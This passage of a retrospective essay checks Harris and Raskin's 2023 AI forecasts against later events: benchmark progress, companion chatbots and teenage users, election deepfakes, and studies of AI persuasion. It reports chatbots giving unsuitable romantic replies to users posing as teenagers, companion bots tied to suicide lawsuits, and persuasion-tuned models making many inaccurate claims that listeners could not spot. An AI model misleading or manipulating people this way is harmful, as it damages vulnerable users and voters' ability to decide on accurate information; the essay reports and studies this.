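He also suggested that OpenAI had built Whisper, its speech-to-text program, to turn videos and podcasts into training data. The *New York Times* supported this in April 2024, when it reported that OpenAI had used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos and had trained GPT-4 on the text.

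Raskin used MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to show that even experts underestimate progress. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid professional forecasters to predict scores on it, and they expected 52% by 2025. Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022, about three years early. Raskin's account was accurate, but he picked the most dramatic of four forecasts. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) shows that progress was slower than the forecasters expected on another of the four, a test of how well image-recognition systems resist deliberate tampering.

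Raskin then made a forecast of his own, that AI would probably reach "100% of these tests this year".

| Date | System | MATH score |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Best model when the test came out | 6.9% |
| June 2022 | Minerva | 50.3% |
| August 2023 | GPT-4, writing code to check its answers | 84.3% |
| September 2024 | OpenAI's o1 | 94.8% |

He was wrong about 2023, but by only about a year, and he came much closer than the professionals had. He also spoke of "expert level", which is lower than 100%. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% on the test.

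As of December 2026, the broader claim looks much stronger than it did in the talk. AI writes most of the leading labs' code and does a growing share of their research. It has also proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, which, unlike competition problems, had no known answers. It proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026).

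There is also direct evidence that progress has sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR used OpenAI's records of how well its models predict unseen text to calculate that their error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown.

Raskin's "double exponential" is a stronger claim. In exponential growth, a quantity doubles at regular intervals, while in double exponential growth the intervals keep getting shorter. METR found one change of pace, which is not enough to establish that pattern, and its calculation does not separate AI's contribution from that of human researchers or extra computing power. The change also came roughly three years after Raskin said the threshold had been crossed.

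### The race to intimacy

The speakers predicted a race to intimacy and used Snapchat's My AI as an example. It had given Raskin romantic advice when he posed as a young teenager. One conversation can't show how often a chatbot fails, but *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler got similarly unsuitable replies when he posed as a teenager a few days later. In April 2023 Snap began taking users' ages into account in the chatbot's answers.

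Harris exaggerated the reach of My AI, Snapchat's chatbot. He spoke of 100 million Snapchat users under 25, but in March 2023 only paying subscribers had access to it. Snap gave it to everyone in April, about six weeks after the talk. Britain's data protection regulator investigated whether Snap had properly assessed the risks to children, and closed the case in May 2024 after the company did a fuller review. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission referred a complaint about My AI to the Justice Department.

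The most serious cases involved chatbots designed as companions. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son Sewell Setzer died by suicide. She said he had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. The Center for Humane Technology, which Harris and Raskin co-founded, advised on the case, so it is not a neutral judge of whether their prediction came true. A federal judge allowed most of the claims to proceed in May 2025, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with several families in January 2026, before any court had decided whether the chatbot was to blame. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine brought a similar case against OpenAI over ChatGPT, a general assistant that the company had not sold as a companion.

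Harris had complained that nothing these companies were doing was illegal. That was already doubtful in Italy, where the data protection authority had ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italian users' data a month before the talk. The authority fined the app's developer €5 million in 2025. That September, the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies, including Snap, Meta and OpenAI, about how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. In November, Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users known to be minors that they are talking to a machine.

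It is less clear how far intimacy decides which company wins. In a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that studies children's use of media, 72% of American teenagers said they had used an AI companion at least once. But *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, classified only 1.9% of messages as about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role play. ChatGPT, the most popular chatbot, had grown mainly by helping people with writing, information and practical advice. A small share of a very large number of conversations can still include many vulnerable people, and message counts do not measure how attached they become.

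## Was 2024 the last human election?

Raskin's most quoted forecast was that 2024 would be "the last human election", meaning that people would still decide that one and the change would come later. He explained that humans would stay on as figureheads, but "whoever has the greater compute power will win". He said he did not mainly mean that an AI would run for president in 2028, "although maybe".

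### When the forecast falls due

Raskin said AI would write campaign messages, produce fake images and video, and test every version across the whole population. Bots would also build relationships with voters "over the next six years" to persuade them. Those six years end in March 2029, and the next US presidential election is in November 2028, so it is too early to judge the claims about relationships and computing power. The 2024 elections can show only early signs. Taken literally, the prediction that 2024 would be the last human election already applies to the elections of 2025 and 2026, which people still ran.

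Raskin's prediction would be hard to disprove in 2028, because an election with human figureheads would look much like any other. Campaigns do not publish how much computing power they use, and richer campaigns can buy more of it, so if the side with more computing power wins, the reason may be its money. In The Singju Post's transcript, Raskin also says "you could argue" that the change began in 2012 or 2016, when campaigns started testing messages against each other, which would mean that 2024 was not a turning point.

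Harris and Raskin soon softened the claim, writing in a New York Times essay with Harari that humans might no longer be running the US presidential race by 2028. The Connector's *Clowns to the Left, Jokers to the Right* still mocked the original line by presenting it as bigger news than President Biden's decision to seek re-election.

### Voices and faces as proof of identity

Raskin made two related claims with earlier deadlines. In the talk he said 2023 was the year "all content-based verification breaks". On NBC that spring he said people would be unable to tell real from fake by the election.

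Good evidence supported the first claim. In January 2023 Microsoft had announced a system that could imitate a voice from three seconds of audio. In February the journalist Joseph Cox used a cloned voice to get into his own account at Lloyds Bank. Raskin said that within the previous week criminals had begun using cloned voices to pose as people's relatives, and the Washington Post had just reported such a case.

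Experiments since then mostly support him on recordings heard or seen in isolation:

- Kimberly Mai and colleagues (2023) played real and synthetic speech to 529 people, who spotted the fakes 73% of the time.
- Sarah Barrington and colleagues (2025) used newer voice clones. Listeners took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time, and recognised a cloned voice as artificial only about 60% of the time.
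- Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 56 papers on fake audio, images, video and text. Average accuracy was about 56%, when guessing would give 50%.

These tests remove most of what people normally use to judge a recording. A voter who sees a shocking clip of a candidate can check whether any news organisation has reported it, and a parent can hang up and call the child back. So Raskin's NBC remark was close to right about clips judged in isolation, but it understated what voters could find out.

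Fraud has done real harm, but the figures don't measure how much of it AI caused. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfaked versions of his colleagues. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit said banks had reported more suspected deepfakes from 2023 onwards, especially fake identity documents, which Raskin had also demonstrated. Americans reported $12.5 billion in fraud losses to the Federal Trade Commission in 2024, up from $8.8 billion in 2022, but the commission's totals do not separate scams that used AI.

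"All" was an exaggeration, since many face and document checks still stopped some impostors. Raskin was right that a voice was no longer safe proof of identity, and institutions were slow to react. In July 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was terrified that some banks still accepted a voiceprint to authorise large transfers.

Harris also wrongly told the audience that there were no laws against political deepfakes. In 2019, Texas made it a crime to publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to influence the result, and California passed a civil law the same year.

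### The fake Biden call and Romania's annulled vote

The best-known deepfake of 2024 was a phone call that imitated Biden's voice. It went out to New Hampshire voters two days before the state's presidential primary in January and told them to save their vote for November. The state's attorney general put the number of calls at between 5,000 and 25,000. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording. The magician said it took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact.

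The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and the company that carried the calls paid $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted him for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI. The case shows how cheap voice cloning had become, but a human impressionist could have made the same recording. Biden won the primary easily, and nobody has shown how many people stayed at home because of the calls.

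Romania's case was far more serious. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in the polls, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the vote, citing undeclared campaign funding and the "non-transparent" use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence.

However, the intelligence documents the government released mostly described older methods. Networks of coordinated TikTok accounts promoted Georgescu, and influencers took payment for posts they did not label as political advertising. No deepfake was central to the case. AI was involved mainly through TikTok's recommendation system, which chose the videos people saw. The talk called this kind of AI "first contact", so the Romanian case supports the speakers' warnings about social media much better than it supports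 Raskin's forecast about AI-made persuasion.

### What the counts of deepfakes show

Researchers who counted AI fakes in the 2024 elections generally found fewer than they had feared. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, identified 16 viral cases in the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined. In November it reported no conclusive evidence that AI had changed the result of the US election, but warned that there was too little data to be sure. Meta said that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year. This self-reported figure excludes content the fact-checkers did not review.

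The most detailed audit is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They went through every case that the magazine WIRED had collected from elections around the world in 2024. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. For the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost a few hundred dollars at most.

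Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the hard part of spreading a falsehood is reaching people who want to believe it, and that AI does not make this easier. They cite the News Literacy Project's finding that simple edits and mislabelled footage appeared seven times as often as AI content in false claims about the US election. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) found that only a fraction of the political deepfakes they studied were deceptive.

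Other researchers saw a bigger problem. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a group of scientists, found generative AI in 80% of the 2024 national elections it examined, and judged its role harmful in 69% of the 215 incidents it recorded. This is compatible with the lower counts, because a single incident is enough to include a country in the 80%. *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, attributes several "electoral shocks" to AI. It says a fake recording of a liberal candidate discussing vote-rigging may have swayed Slovakia's "razor-thin" 2023 election. His party lost by about five percentage points, and there is no reliable estimate of how many votes the recording changed.

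AI could still have had an effect even though few fakes went viral. The audits rely on cases that somebody noticed and could identify as AI, so they miss most machine-written text and nearly everything in private messages. They would also miss small effects, which can decide a close election. The US presidential election of 2000 came down to 537 votes out of almost six million in Florida, so changing one vote in a thousand there would have been more than enough to reverse the result.

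Fakes can also do damage by giving people a reason to reject real evidence. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris was AI-generated. Nate Persily, a law professor at Stanford, argued in the Ash Center's *AI and the 2024 Elections* that "AI panic is itself a democracy problem", because deepfakes were rare but public fear of them was common. That criticism applies to Harris and Raskin, since telling people they can no longer recognise the truth may encourage them to stop trying.

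### Does more computing power persuade more people?

The audits provide little evidence about conversation, which mattered most in Raskin's account of bots that befriend voters. In the largest test of AI in political conversations, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with one of 19 language models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation. A chat with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

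Bigger models did persuade better. But computing power was a weak lever compared with what developers did after the first stage of training:

| Change | Extra persuasion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a program trained to predict persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
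| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

In the researchers' model, using *r* times as much computing power adds about 1.59 × log₁₀(*r*) points, so a developer would need 10^(3.5 ÷ 1.59), or about 160 times as much, to gain 3.5 points this way. The program that picked persuasive replies also made a small open model, one that can run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. These results are poor support for the claim that "whoever has the greater compute power will win" and suggest that a small group with the right training data could compete with a rich one. The small benefit from tailoring also counts against Harris's warning about "perfectly personalized narratives".

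The gains in persuasion came with lower accuracy. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that combining the most persuasive methods would move people by 16 points on average, and that about 30% of the claims would be inaccurate. False claims did not seem to be what made the models persuasive, though, since one model that the researchers told to make things up was no more convincing.

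In a *Nature* paper published in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' support for candidates rather than policies. About two months before the 2024 US election, they had 2,306 Americans talk to a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump one moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him (Waldron 2026, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*). The 3.9-point shift was about four times the effect of traditional adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. Before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points.

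The 3.9-point shift is a change on a scale of support, not the percentage of voters who changed sides. About a third of the effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (Nature Asia, 2025) reports that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. That makes the results more impressive in one way, but the participants had also agreed to listen.

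### AlphaPersuade

Raskin said AlphaPersuade would become "better than any known human at persuasion" by playing against itself. In written conversation, ordinary commercial models have now largely reached that level without such training. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 against several groups of people who could win cash prizes. The AI beat 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, and professional canvassers by 5.9. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity for years increased it by 7 pence.

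The AI's main advantage was speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and listeners mostly could not tell which claims were false.

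Raskin was right about where the technology was going, but in March 2023 he said this was "completely possible with today's technology", and these results come from models released two or more years later. Self-play is also harder in persuasion than in Go, because the rules of Go determine who has won, while two chatbots convincing each other does not show that they can convince a person. The claim about "any known human" also goes beyond the evidence, because the experiments did not test speech or persuaders whom the listeners already knew and trusted.

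Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a campaign persuaded one voter in 20 to have such a conversation, average opinion across the electorate would move by about 0.6 points at first and 0.1 points months later. Even that would require people to argue with a chatbot for 14 minutes, the typical length in the study, without being paid.

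Bots that keep talking to the same person for years, as Raskin predicted, might prevent the fading. Nobody has tested this over a period close to six years. Campaigns have begun using AI to hold two-way text conversations with voters, according to reports that Hackenburg and colleagues cite.

### The elections of 2025 and 2026

Deepfakes became more common in 2025, but there was no clear sign that they decided a national election. Days before Ireland's presidential election in October, a fake news video showed the left-wing candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63% of the vote. Romania reran its annulled election in May, after the authorities barred Georgescu from standing, and the centrist Nicușor Dan won.

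AI became an ordinary campaign tool in the US midterms of November 2026. By 4 September the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) had counted at least 164 political adverts made or enhanced with AI, with just under $80 million spent on them. By October the total was 220 adverts and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). In *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, the project's co-director explains that these figures are too low because many states do not require campaigns to label AI.

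Some of the adverts were lifelike. PolitiFact reported that Citizens for Sanity published six in Texas mocking the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico, including one in which he appears to say that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist". Chatbots were not a reliable way to check such material. In tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves (Ahmed 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The chatbots did consistently push back against election conspiracy theories.

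Most of the AI adverts that the Wesleyan Media Project had found by September favoured Republicans, but Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. AI advertising therefore did not outweigh everything else that influenced voters. It may still have helped individual candidates, and the number of adverts does not measure computing power.

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the Democratic victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue, according to *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Hashim and The Information were both writing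 about AI as a political issue, and voters can turn against AI companies without AI having manipulated them, so neither view settles Raskin's forecast.

Many voters now choose to ask chatbots for political information. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election details through an AI search summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source of election information. They had reason to be cautious, as McQue (2026) reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates, which raised concerns that they could influence people's decisions.

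Campaigns have noticed the change. Run for Something, a left-wing group, launched a service that tracks what chatbots say about candidates and suggests ways to influence it. Xinhua quotes Eric Wilson, who runs a centre for campaign innovation on the right, as saying, "We're campaigning for the AI vote now." This gives "compute wins" a more plausible meaning than the one Raskin described. If enough voters rely on a few chatbots, their makers could influence elections by choosing which positions the chatbots argue for, regardless of which campaign has more computing power.
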